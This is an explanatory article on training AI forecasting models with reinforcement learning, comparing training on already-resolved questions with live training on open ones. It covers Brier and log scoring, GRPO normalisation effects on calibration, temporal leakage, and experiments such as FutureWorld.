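# Training AI forecasters on resolved past questions or on live open questions

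## What the two training regimes are

A forecasting question asks how likely a future event is, in terms exact enough that nobody can reasonably dispute the answer afterwards. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, which asks whether SpaceX's Starship rocket will lift off before 1 May 2023. According to a background note, the company has its launch licence and has just called off an attempt because of a frozen valve. To count as a Yes under the resolution criterion, the rocket must leave the pad intact and under its own power before the deadline. A question resolves when its stated criteria settle the outcome. This one opened on 17 April and was due to close on 30 April, but it resolved early, as a Yes, on 20 April.

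People answer such questions on forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and on prediction markets such as Polymarket, where the price of a share that pays out on Yes serves as a probability. Language models now answer them too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, though the institute last collected those people's forecasts in 2024.

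A developer can also use such questions to train a model, grading it by comparing its probabilities with the real outcomes. Nobody has to judge the model's reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) places forecasting in a grey zone between tasks that a program can check and tasks that it cannot, because a forecast has no right answer on the day the model makes it but will have one eventually. A developer can wait for that answer, or can use questions that have already been resolved and present them to the model as if they were still open.

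### Four dates on one timeline

Each training example has four dates. The knowledge cutoff is the latest date the model's pretraining data is supposed to cover. The forecast date is the real or simulated date of the forecast, and the model may use only information available by then. The resolution date comes after the forecast date, and the time between them is the horizon. The training update date is the day the developer changes the model's weights based on the forecast's grade.

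In an invented example, a forecasting site publishes the question "Will the Harrow Bridge reopen to traffic by 30 June 2026?" on 1 May. The first cars cross on 20 June, so the question resolves Yes. The model has a knowledge cutoff of 31 December 2025.

In the replayed version, a developer collects the question in September 2026 along with thousands of others that have resolved since the cutoff. The developer picks 15 May as the forecast date and tells the model that this is today's date. The model gets point-in-time tools, meaning search and data tools that return only what was available on 15 May. It writes its forecast on 10 September. A program compares the forecast with the known outcome within seconds, and the developer can update the model the same day.

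In the waiting version, the developer puts the question to the model on 15 May itself. The model searches the web as it stands that day and outputs a probability, which the system stores along with the searches and the reasoning. When the bridge opens 36 days later, on 20 June, the system attaches a reward to the stored attempt, and it updates the model on 21 June.

| | Resolved-question training | Live training |
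|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | 31 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 |
| Forecast date | 15 May 2026 (simulated) | 15 May 2026 (real) |
| Resolution | 20 June 2026 | 20 June 2026 |
| Training update | 10 September 2026 | 21 June 2026 |
| *Day the model actually runs* | *10 September 2026* | *15 May 2026* |

The four dates fall in the same order in both columns. The regimes differ in the last row, which shows whether the model answers before or after the question resolves. **Resolved-question training**, or retrodiction, is reinforcement learning on questions whose outcomes the trainer already knows but the model should not. **Live training** is reinforcement learning on questions that are still open when the model answers, and the trainer adds the reward once the outcome is known.

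On 10 September the news of the bridge's reopening is all over the internet, so a developer using retrodiction has to keep it away from the model. On 15 May there was no such news to keep out. Temporal leakage is any path by which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. To avoid it, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests AI forecasters only on open questions, because no training data can contain an outcome that has not happened yet.

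Besides leakage, the regimes differ in how much training signal each yields, how much the training period differs from the period when people use the model, and how the model's knowledge of the world ages.

### Scoring a probability

Both regimes need a rule for scoring probability forecasts against outcomes. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

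The log score (also called cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 70% scores 0.36 on a Yes and 1.20 on a No. The two rules differ most at extreme probabilities. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite log score.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. (Strictly proper, in fact: no other report does equally well.) Suppose the true chance of the bridge reopening on time is 70%, and consider four possible reports:

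| Reported probability | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

The algebra behind the Brier column is short. If the true probability is p and the report is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

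The forecaster cannot control the p(1 − p) part, which comes from the event's own uncertainty. The other part is zero only when f equals p. When p is 70%, exaggerating to 90% adds the same penalty as retreating to 50%.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property, such as one that penalizes the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. If the true chance is 70%, reporting 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42, while reporting 100% has one of only 0.30. A model trained on that rule would learn to round every forecast to 0% or 100%.

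A proper scoring rule favors the right forecast only on average, though, and a single outcome can mislead badly. In Levy's example of a die roll, the right forecast for a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.69 and a reckless 100% gets a perfect 0. To avoid this problem, Levy took heavily traded questions on Polymarket and rewarded the model for matching the market price. The price is a less noisy target than the outcome, but the model can learn only what the price already reflects. Although the questions are open, this method is neither live training nor retrodiction as defined above, because it needs no outcome.

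### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It chooses what to write and which tools to call. One complete attempt at a question, including the searches, reasoning and final probability, is called a rollout. Each rollout receives a reward, usually the negative of its Brier score so that higher is better, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward rollouts more likely.

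A reward of −0.09 may be poor on an easy question and excellent on a hard one. The update therefore uses the advantage, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as how much better an action is than the average in the same situation. Some older methods train a second network to estimate that average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems, instead has the policy answer the same question several times and uses the mean reward of those answers as the average. According to Levy, this reduces memory use by about 40%.

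In its simplest, mean-centred form, the advantage of rollout i in a group of G rollouts is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G,

where r stands for the reward. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage, because nothing in the outcome reveals which step of the reasoning helped.

Suppose four rollouts on the bridge question end in forecasts of 40%, 50%, 70% and 80%:

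| Forecast | Reward after a Yes | Advantage after a Yes | Advantage after a No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.36 | −0.175 | +0.225 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.065 | +0.135 |
| 70% | −0.09 | +0.095 | −0.105 |
| 80% | −0.04 | +0.145 | −0.255 |

Because the bridge reopened, the update most strengthens the reasoning that led to the 80% forecast. If a crane had failed in June and the bridge had stayed closed, the update from the same four rollouts would have most strengthened the reasoning behind the lowest forecast. The scoring rule favors accurate probabilities only on average, over many questions. If the true chance was 70%, the advantages averaged over both outcomes are −0.055, −0.005, +0.035 and +0.025, with the highest going to the 70% forecast.

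DeepSeek's original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this biases training towards questions on which the rollouts' rewards barely differ. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, the division inflates the advantages of eight attempts that split seven to one, compared with those of an evenly split group.

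In forecasting, dividing by the standard deviation can badly distort the updates. Suppose two rollouts give probabilities of 69% and 71% on a question that resolves Yes. Their rewards differ by 0.012, and the division turns them into advantages of −1 and +1. Two rollouts at 20% and 90% have rewards that differ by 0.63, but they get the same advantages. A trivial disagreement therefore changes the weights as much as a serious one, and the update loses the size of the error, which a proper scoring rule is meant to measure. Mean-centring the rewards without dividing them keeps that information. Large errors then have a large effect on the update, which could make training unstable, but the Brier score limits the damage because it cannot exceed 1.

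GRPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. For each token, it computes the ratio of the updated model's probability to that of the model that generated the rollout, and it stops rewarding changes that push this ratio past a set limit. The limit matters little when the two models are nearly the same. In live training, a rollout may be weeks old when its reward arrives, and if the developer has kept training in the meantime, the difference between the two models (the policy lag) can be large.

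### From dated news to outcome rewards

The idea of replaying the past predates the use of reinforcement learning for it. Because the answers to questions about future events aren't yet known, *ForecastQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) used news articles from 2019. Crowdworkers read the articles and wrote questions that would have counted as forecasts before the article appeared. Each of the 10,392 questions has a timestamp, and the model may read only articles published before it. The best model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, about 19 points below people.

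Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, found many of those crowdworkers' questions ambiguous or nonsensical. They built their own dataset, Autocast, from 6,707 forecasting tournament questions and more than 200 gigabytes of news sorted by date. They also made an argument for retrodiction that still holds. People cannot practise by estimating how likely the Soviet Union's collapse looked in 1980, because they know it happened, but a model can train on past events if its data stops early enough. Their models reached 65% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, against 92% for the human crowd. Both projects used supervised training, so the model learned to output the recorded answer (or, in part of Autocast, the crowd's forecast) and was not rewarded for good reasoning.

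Halawi and colleagues came closer to learning by trial. They had language models produce 73,632 reasoned forecasts on past questions and kept those with a better Brier score than the human crowd's. To avoid teaching overconfidence, they dropped forecasts more than 15 percentage points away from the crowd's. That left 13,253, and they fine-tuned GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000. Using the fine-tuned model in the full system, which also searched the news, improved its score on later questions only slightly, from 0.186 to 0.179. The crowd scored 0.149. The method trains only on good forecasts, whereas GRPO also uses bad ones, by making the model less likely to produce answers that scored below their group's average. Halawi and colleagues also proposed "postdiction", in which a newer language model writes questions about events that it has seen and an older one has not, so that training would not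 depend on the limited supply of tournament questions.

Reinforcement learning directly on outcomes began in 2025, when Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with the negative Brier score as the reward (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*). Live training followed within a year. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first open environment in which a model learns directly from the outcomes of its own predictions about the future.

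## Training on resolved questions, step by step

In retrodiction, the developer collects resolved questions, fixes a forecast date for each and gathers evidence from before that date. The model makes several forecasts on every question, a program scores them immediately, and the developer updates the weights. The developer then tests the model on questions from a later period to see whether it has learned anything that applies to them. *OpenForecaster*, a post about one such project, explains that developers use past events because a trainer would wait weeks for any useful signal from events that haven't happened yet.

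Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe the set-up formally, with two roles. The predictor is the model in training. At time t it sees only text dated t or earlier, plus the description of an event that will resolve by some later time s, and it outputs a probability p. The resolver is a separate language model with fixed weights. It reads sources published after t and determines whether the event happened (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The predictor's reward is the log score, written so that higher is better:

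y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

The resolver does not see the prediction, so a persuasive argument from the predictor cannot affect how it resolves the question. If the resolver misreads the news, the reward is wrong, but the predictor cannot learn to exploit that error by writing differently.

The same definitions would fit live training, but in the experiment every question had resolved before training began, so the researchers had to hide later news from the predictor. They gave it only articles published by time t and discarded any with a missing or ambiguous date.

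### A worked example

Thinking Machines Lab's *Forecasting with RL* is a simple public recipe for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. It trains either of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B or GLM-5.3, on prediction-market questions from the Prophet Arena collection. The data file holds 1,200 snapshots of 869 events. Each snapshot records the news and market prices for an event at one moment. An event often contains several markets, and each market becomes a separate yes-or-no question. For example, a football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid in July 2025 yields three questions, which ask whether Paris Saint-Germain will win, whether Real Madrid will win, and whether they will tie.

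The recipe sets the forecast date at the earliest snapshot of each market, which gives the longest horizon and the least information. For the match, that is 12:01 UTC on 8 July, 33 hours before the market closed. The prompt contains the names of the event and the market, six short summaries of background articles (one covers the Paris team's successes that season), the resolution criterion, the closing time, and an instruction to answer with a single number between 0 and 1. It omits the market price and the outcome. The model has no search engine or other tools, so it can consult only the summaries.

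The next step is to split the questions into training and validation sets by date. The 613 events that closed before 20 October 2025 go into the training set, and the 207 first observed on or after that date go into the validation set. The recipe drops the remaining 49, which were open across the boundary. Suppose a market on an interest-rate decision opened on 10 October and closed on 5 November. As a training question, it would teach the model about early November, which the validation questions also cover. As a validation question, it would have a forecast date earlier than some of the outcomes the model had trained on, so the model could be drawing on hindsight. All markets of one event also stay on the same side of the split, because training on the Paris win would reveal the answer to the Real Madrid question.

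The split leaves 3,587 training questions and 1,180 validation questions, which the default settings cut to 1,024 and 256. At each training step, the program draws 16 questions and the model writes 32 forecasts for each. The reward is 1 − (p − y)², one minus the Brier score, so a perfect forecast earns 1, a forecast of 50% earns 0.75, and an answer that the program cannot read earns 0. Since the outcomes are already known, the program can compute all 512 rewards as soon as the model finishes writing. It then updates a small set of added weights, a technique called LoRA. The full run has 128 steps, or two passes through the training questions, and produces 65,536 scored forecasts.

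Every 16 steps, the model forecasts the validation questions, eight times each. A selection of the results:

| Average validation reward | Step 0 | Step 48 | Step 64 | Step 96 | Step 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.7998 | 0.8222 | 0.8262 | 0.8071 | 0.8294 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7952 | 0.8058 | 0.8413 | 0.8309 | 0.8475 |
| *Always answering 50%* | 0.7500 | | | | |
| *Always answering the training set's base rate* | 0.7709 | | | | |

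A forecaster that reads nothing and always predicts the base rate, the share of training questions that resolved Yes, scores 0.7709. GLM-5.3 beat that score by 0.024 before training and by 0.077 after. Qwen3.8-27B's lead roughly doubled, from 0.029 to 0.059.

Thinking Machines Lab calls the improvement consistent, which is a slight overstatement. Qwen3.8-27B lost most of its gain between steps 64 and 96 before recovering it, and GLM-5.3 had a similar dip around step 48. Because there are only 256 questions, some of them about the same event, the last figure in each row is less reliable than the finding that every later checkpoint beat the starting one. Some of the gain is also unrelated to forecasting skill. At the start, 1.4% of GLM-5.3's answers were unreadable, and by the end none were. If those answers counted as zero in validation too, fixing the format accounts for about a fifth of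 the model's improvement.

Most of the progress came in the first pass through the questions. In their 2025 run on Polymarket questions, Turtel and colleagues allowed only one pass, in chronological order, because they found that further passes led to severe overfitting. The program grades all 32 forecasts on a question against the same outcome, so they provide less data than their number suggests. On a second pass, the model can earn reward by remembering that Real Madrid lost, which doesn't help it forecast future matches.

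### Evidence fixed before training

In the Tinker recipe, the model receives each question with research that someone else has already done. This frozen context keeps costs low because the developer gathers the material once and needs no search engine during training. It also makes the forecasts within a group directly comparable, because all 32 rest on the same six summaries and any difference in reward comes from how the model interpreted them.

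Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 this way on a larger scale, using 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random forecast date between the opening and the scheduled close, and pasted news headlines from before that date into the prompt. In a further experiment, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles and other dated material. *Curating the Future*, which also makes training questions from daily news, found that training on them without careful selection made forecasts worse.

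For the test, Turtel and colleagues used 1,265 later questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. These are the Brier scores:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions | 0.199 |
| Trained on 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 |

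Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The table cannot show how much the extra 100,000 questions contributed, since the last trained entry also combines seven forecasts. Its lead over o1 is statistically significant, though not by much. A simulated betting strategy suggests that the trained model knew some things that the price did not reflect: one-share bets on every test question earned $52 on an outlay of $433, almost all of it on questions that the market had priced between 40% and 60%. (The simulation added a cent to each trade for costs.)

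*Future-as-Label* reports larger gains from fewer questions. After a single pass through 5,120 generated questions, with four forecasts on each, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 human-written Metaculus questions. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The weak starting point explains part of the gain, because a badly calibrated model can improve a lot just by learning how confident its forecasts should be. Before training, Qwen3-32B was barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Its calibration error (the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen) was 0.22, and training halved it.

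The research in a frozen prompt can be much richer than a list of headlines. At the forecasting company Mantic, search agents compile research on the question, and a second model reads it and produces the forecast. Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and their colleagues trained only the second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions (*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). They tested it on a Metaculus scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general-purpose models that they tried. Forecasting 18.8% every time, the rate of Yes outcomes in the previous quarter's tournament, would have scored 22.3. The trained model also made different errors from the others, and the best mixture of five forecasts took two from it and one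 each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

The same training added about 3 points instead of 7 when the prompt didn't include the research, which suggests that evidence matters for learning as well as for forecasting. A model given only the question can learn that dramatic events are rare and deadlines often slip, but it gets no practice in weighing one report against another.

Frozen context also sets a ceiling. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, make this precise by comparing three probabilities for the same event. Let q be the best possible forecast from everything published by the forecast date, h the best possible forecast from what the model has actually read, and p the forecast that it reports. Averaged over many questions, and provided that no later information leaks in, the Brier score exceeds the best achievable one by

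E[(q − h)²] + E[(h − p)²].

Ye and colleagues call these terms the information gap and the reporting gap. If the developer has fixed what the model reads, h is fixed too, and training can reduce only the reporting gap. Longer training can't supply an article that the original search missed. Jeen and colleagues acknowledged this limit in a later paper, *Reaching the frontier of AI forecasting with reinforcement learning*, and proposed moving the search into the training loop as the natural next test.

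### Searching during training

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. Each question had at least $5,000 of trading and a price between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, so the crowd had not already settled it. Forecast dates fell 7 to 90 days before resolution. In each rollout, the model had up to ten turns to run three web searches, open pages, read old versions of Wikipedia articles and fetch economic data that stopped at the forecast date. A filter removed later material.

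The objective shows what changes. With frozen context c, training maximizes the average reward over forecasts that the model makes from a question and a given context:

J = E over (question, c, outcome) of E[1 − (p − y)² | question, c].

With search in the loop, c disappears from the data. The model produces a trajectory τ of searches, reading and reasoning, and the reward depends on the probability at the end of it:

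J = E over (question, outcome) of E[1 − (p_τ − y)² | question, tools limited to the forecast date].

The search queries are now part of the model's output, so the update makes queries more likely if they led to good forecasts. Searching also makes the comparison between rollouts noisier. Eight rollouts on the same question may retrieve eight different sets of articles, and one can score highest because a search happened to find the right page.

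In one example rollout from a variant of the experiment, the question was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, and the forecast date was 11 June. The trained model started with an estimate of 15%. Two searches returned material about the nuclear deal that Trump left in 2018 and about the 2024 election, and the estimate fell to 8%. The last search found an Al Jazeera article from April 2026 about negotiations then under way, and the estimate rose to 75%. The model then reread the resolution criteria, which required Trump to attend in person. Because the article described talks through intermediaries, the model submitted 20%. No meeting took place. GRPO gives one reward to a whole rollout, so if this had been a training question, lowering the estimate to 8% based on outdated material would have received the same reward as carefully reading the criteria.

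Training took 33 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. The trained model's average Brier score on 265 later questions was 0.254. With the same tools and limits, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had already replaced with newer models, scored 0.256, and three other commercial models scored between 0.273 and 0.286. Afifi and colleagues describe their model as beating every frontier model they tested.

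The trained model won, but it scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have. The test counts a missing forecast as 0.25, so a model that declined every question would have come first. The market price scored about 0.189 on these questions. The trained model's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 was only 0.002, which could be due to chance. If the difference between the two models' scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of just 0.1, the standard error over 265 questions would be 0.006, three times the lead. On the 104 questions that the market priced between 30% and 70%, a subset Afifi and colleagues had chosen in advance, the lead grew to 0.007, but the trained model scored 0.274, worse than the market's 0.232.

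The cost comparison is more reliable. A forecast from the small model cost about 1 cent, compared with 24 cents for Claude Opus 4.5. Training also lowered the small model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and got it to submit a forecast almost always, after it had failed to do so on 21% of questions.

It is less clear whether the model learned to search better. Search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout, which Afifi and colleagues interpret as growing discipline about evidence. But the system allowed only three searches, so the 3.8 average must include refused attempts, and part of the fall may just be the model learning the limit. Calibration improved at least as much in a variant with search switched off, from 0.170 to 0.103, so that improvement did not depend on learning to search. Ye and colleagues, who also trained a model to search, separated the effects of better reporting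 and better evidence by giving different models the same collected articles. Better reporting improved the trained model's score by about 0.06, and better evidence improved it by only 0.01 to 0.02.

In the experiment by Afifi and colleagues, access to the market price affected the models' scores far more than training did. When the models could look up the price, they all scored between 0.186 and 0.215. Hiding it worsened the commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 and the small model's by about 0.04, several times as much as any effect of training that they measured. Which of two forecasters scores better can therefore depend on which one has access to the price. Afifi and colleagues hid the price during training because a model that can copy the crowd gains little from doing its own research.

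### Why dividing by the standard deviation distorts probabilities

The original version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. This hides the size of an error and shifts the probability that training pushes the model toward, which can undo the scoring rule's incentive to give accurate probabilities.

Take two rollouts that forecast 70% and 90% for an event whose true probability is 70%. The advantages come out as follows:

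| Method | Forecast | Advantage after a Yes | Advantage after a No | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | 70% | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| Subtract the mean | 90% | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | 70% | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | 90% | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The bolder forecast scores slightly better in seven cases out of ten and much worse in the other three. Under the Brier score, the large losses outweigh the small gains, as they should. After the division, gains and losses count equally, so training favours the forecast that scores better more often and pushes the model towards 90%.

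Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out the general mechanism for yes-or-no outcomes, and Ye and colleagues extended it to questions with any number of outcomes. Subtracting the group's mean is harmless. In a group of G rollouts it multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, which leaves the direction unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation is different, because the size of the divisor depends on what happened in the world. Let q(k) be the right probability of outcome k given what the model has read, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the rewards that the model's forecasts would receive if k occurred. With a large group, training then pushes the model as though the right probability were

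q̃(k) = [q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)] / Σⱼ [q(j) / (σ(j) + ε)],

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The target is correct only if σ is the same for every outcome. For a model whose forecasts cluster around 90%, it is not. After a Yes, all the rewards are high and close together, so the divisor is small and the update large. After a No, the rewards are further apart, and the division shrinks the very penalty that should have taught the model caution.

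If a group's forecasts all lie close to some value m, then σ for a No is m/(1 − m) times σ for a Yes, under either the Brier or the log score. Dividing by σ multiplies the odds of the target by that factor. A model that correctly says 70%, or odds of 7 to 3, therefore has a target with odds of 49 to 9, which is 84%. Once the model says 84%, the target is 93%. In this way, training pushes forecasts above 50% towards 100% and those below 50% towards zero.

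Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with known probabilities. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of Yes, and trained a minimal model that could output any whole percentage from 1 to 99. With the division, the trained model answered 1% for every category with a true rate below 50% and 99% for every category with a rate above 50%. Its calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 without the division. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether turning down one gene in a laboratory experiment would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

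Accuracy hardly differed in either experiment. Forecasts of 70% and 99% both count as correct if the event happens, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. The simulation gave nearly the same results with and without the clipping that limits each GRPO update, so clipping was not the cause.

Forecasts of real events show the same distortion. In 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. Removing the division lowered that share to 7.9%, but it also made some answers drift between English and Chinese or break off into fragments. For the larger run, the team added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign-language text and missing explanations.

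Many questions in Ye and colleagues' comparison had more than two possible outcomes. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2. Models trained on the Brier reward scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, but roughly half of that difference came from unreadable answers, of which there were 121 with the division and 3 without. The runs rewarded with the log score are a cleaner test because both models gave about the same small number of unreadable answers. The gap was just as wide, at 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without. Overconfidence was again the main symptom, although under the formula, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another when there are several outcomes.

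## Training on open questions, step by step

A developer who trains on open questions has to wait for each outcome. FutureWorld, a live environment that Han and colleagues introduced in April 2026, keeps the wait to about a day by using only questions that should resolve by the following evening.

### One day in FutureWorld

Each day's questions come from 72 websites on many subjects. A program fills templates with information from them to produce yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. A language model then removes questions that are trivial, unsafe to publish or impossible to settle with public evidence. An average of 2,047 questions remained over seven counts.

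The system cuts these to 500. It sorts them by keyword into subject areas and divides the 500 places among the areas as equally as the supply of questions allows. Within each area, it converts the questions into vectors that represent their meaning, groups the vectors into as many clusters as the area has places, and picks one question from each cluster. Two questions about neighbouring temperature bands in Dallas would probably fall into the same cluster, so the system would keep only one.

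At 20:00 the model receives the 500 questions and generates four rollouts for each. It has to search Google at least once before it gives a probability. The system stores the queries, the search results, the reasoning and the forecast, and leaves the reward blank.

At 20:30 the next day, programs written for each source look up what happened. The system attaches the outcome to the stored rollouts and computes each reward as the negative Brier score. An unreadable forecast gets −1, the same reward as complete confidence in the wrong answer. GRPO then updates the weights using the four rollouts on each question. It skips the text that Google returned, since the model did not write it.

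Many lookups fail because a source publishes late or an event is canceled. Over five days of observation, the system could not retrieve an outcome for 35.65% of the questions at the scheduled time, and it permanently discards those questions. At that rate, about 322 of the 500 questions and 1,287 of the 2,000 rollouts are used in the update.

### Eight days of training

Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight consecutive days, saving a checkpoint after each day. The models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which have about 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They gave all nine checkpoints of each model, including the untrained one, the same 500 questions on the same day, so that no checkpoint had easier questions or fresher news than another. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, and the Brier score and calibration error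 improved. The final checkpoints beat the untrained models in most subject areas.

A second test used formats that the models had not trained on, including multiple-choice questions with up to 26 options and numerical predictions such as the price of hogs in China. All three models improved here too, and on some days a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search. That comparison is unreliable because the test has at most 50 questions a day and GPT-5.4's score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 47.4 on 3 May to 21.7 on 5 May.

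The experiment shows that rewards arriving a day late can train a forecaster. It doesn't show that open questions work better than resolved ones, because it had no control group trained on resolved questions. A fair control would train the same three models on the same number of resolved questions from the same 72 websites, but from earlier weeks and with search results cut off at the forecast date.

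Without that control, the improvement may come from things the model would learn under either regime. For example, templates can produce many questions about narrow ranges, and the temperature in Dallas will usually fall outside any particular two-degree band. A model that initially gives such bands a 40% chance can improve its Brier score considerably by learning to give them 10%, without getting any better at research.

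The models could also look up the odds, because Han and colleagues did not block Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus or Manifold. They acknowledge that such sites can give a model a substantial advantage. Since training reinforces queries that lead to good forecasts, it may have taught the models to search for a market price and copy it. Copying could account for a good part of the improvement, since access to the price affected scores more than training did in the experiment by Afifi and colleagues. Training a second set of models with the sites blocked would show whether it did.

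Discarding questions when the program finds no answer biases training towards events that settle on time. Suppose a question asks whether a statistics office will report inflation above 3% tomorrow, and the office postpones its report. Under a strict reading the answer is No, but the program finds no figure and discards the question. The model therefore gets feedback only when the office reports on time, so training doesn't teach it that reports can be late. Waiting longer would recover some of these cases. For this reason, FutureWorld's daily test looks up outcomes after two days instead of one. The training loop could do the same, but the feedback would arrive later.

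### When the model has changed before the reward arrives

Even with next-day questions, FutureWorld trains each model on rollouts that an earlier version of it wrote. The model answers a new set of questions at 20:00, half an hour before the previous day's outcomes arrive:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 20:00 | Version 1 answers Monday's questions |
| Monday 20:30 | Sunday's outcomes arrive, and training turns version 1 into version 2 |
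| Tuesday 20:00 | Version 2 answers Tuesday's questions |
| Tuesday 20:30 | Monday's outcomes arrive, and version 2 trains on rollouts that version 1 wrote |

The policy lag is therefore one round of training, which is about ten updates if FutureWorld's batch size of 32 means 32 questions, or about forty if it means 32 rollouts.

GRPO's built-in limit on updates also helps to correct for lag. If ρ is the importance ratio, meaning the current model's probability for a token divided by that of the model that wrote it, GRPO maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A. Here A is the rollout's advantage, and the clip function moves any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearer limit. Suppose the old model gave a certain token a probability of 50%. What the update does with that token now depends on how far the model has moved since:

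| Probability now | Ratio | If the rollout scored above average | If it scored below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 | No effect | Pushes the token down, with weight 1.4 |
| 50% | 1 | Pushes the token up, with weight 1 | Pushes the token down, with weight 1 |
| 30% | 0.6 | Pushes the token up, with weight 0.6 | No effect |
| 1% | 0.02 | Pushes the token up, with weight 0.02 | No effect |

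Clipping stops the update once the model has moved far enough in the direction the reward favours. Another problem, shown in the last row, is that the update does very little to restore a line of reasoning if the model has almost stopped using it by the time the outcome supports it.

The correction works well at short lags. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested it on a model with about a billion parameters learning school mathematics. Each batch of rollouts supplied 32 consecutive updates, so the data was up to 32 updates old. With clipping, the final accuracy was between 52% and 54%, about the same as with fresh rollouts. Ignoring the lag, or using the ratios without clipping, lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.3 percentage points. How much lag is tolerable depends on the task, though. On an arithmetic puzzle in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement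 Learning in LLMs?* (2026), GRPO's final reward was 0.72 with eight updates per batch and 0.66 with sixteen. FutureWorld's lag is roughly in this range, and its models still improved, so a one-day wait probably does little harm.

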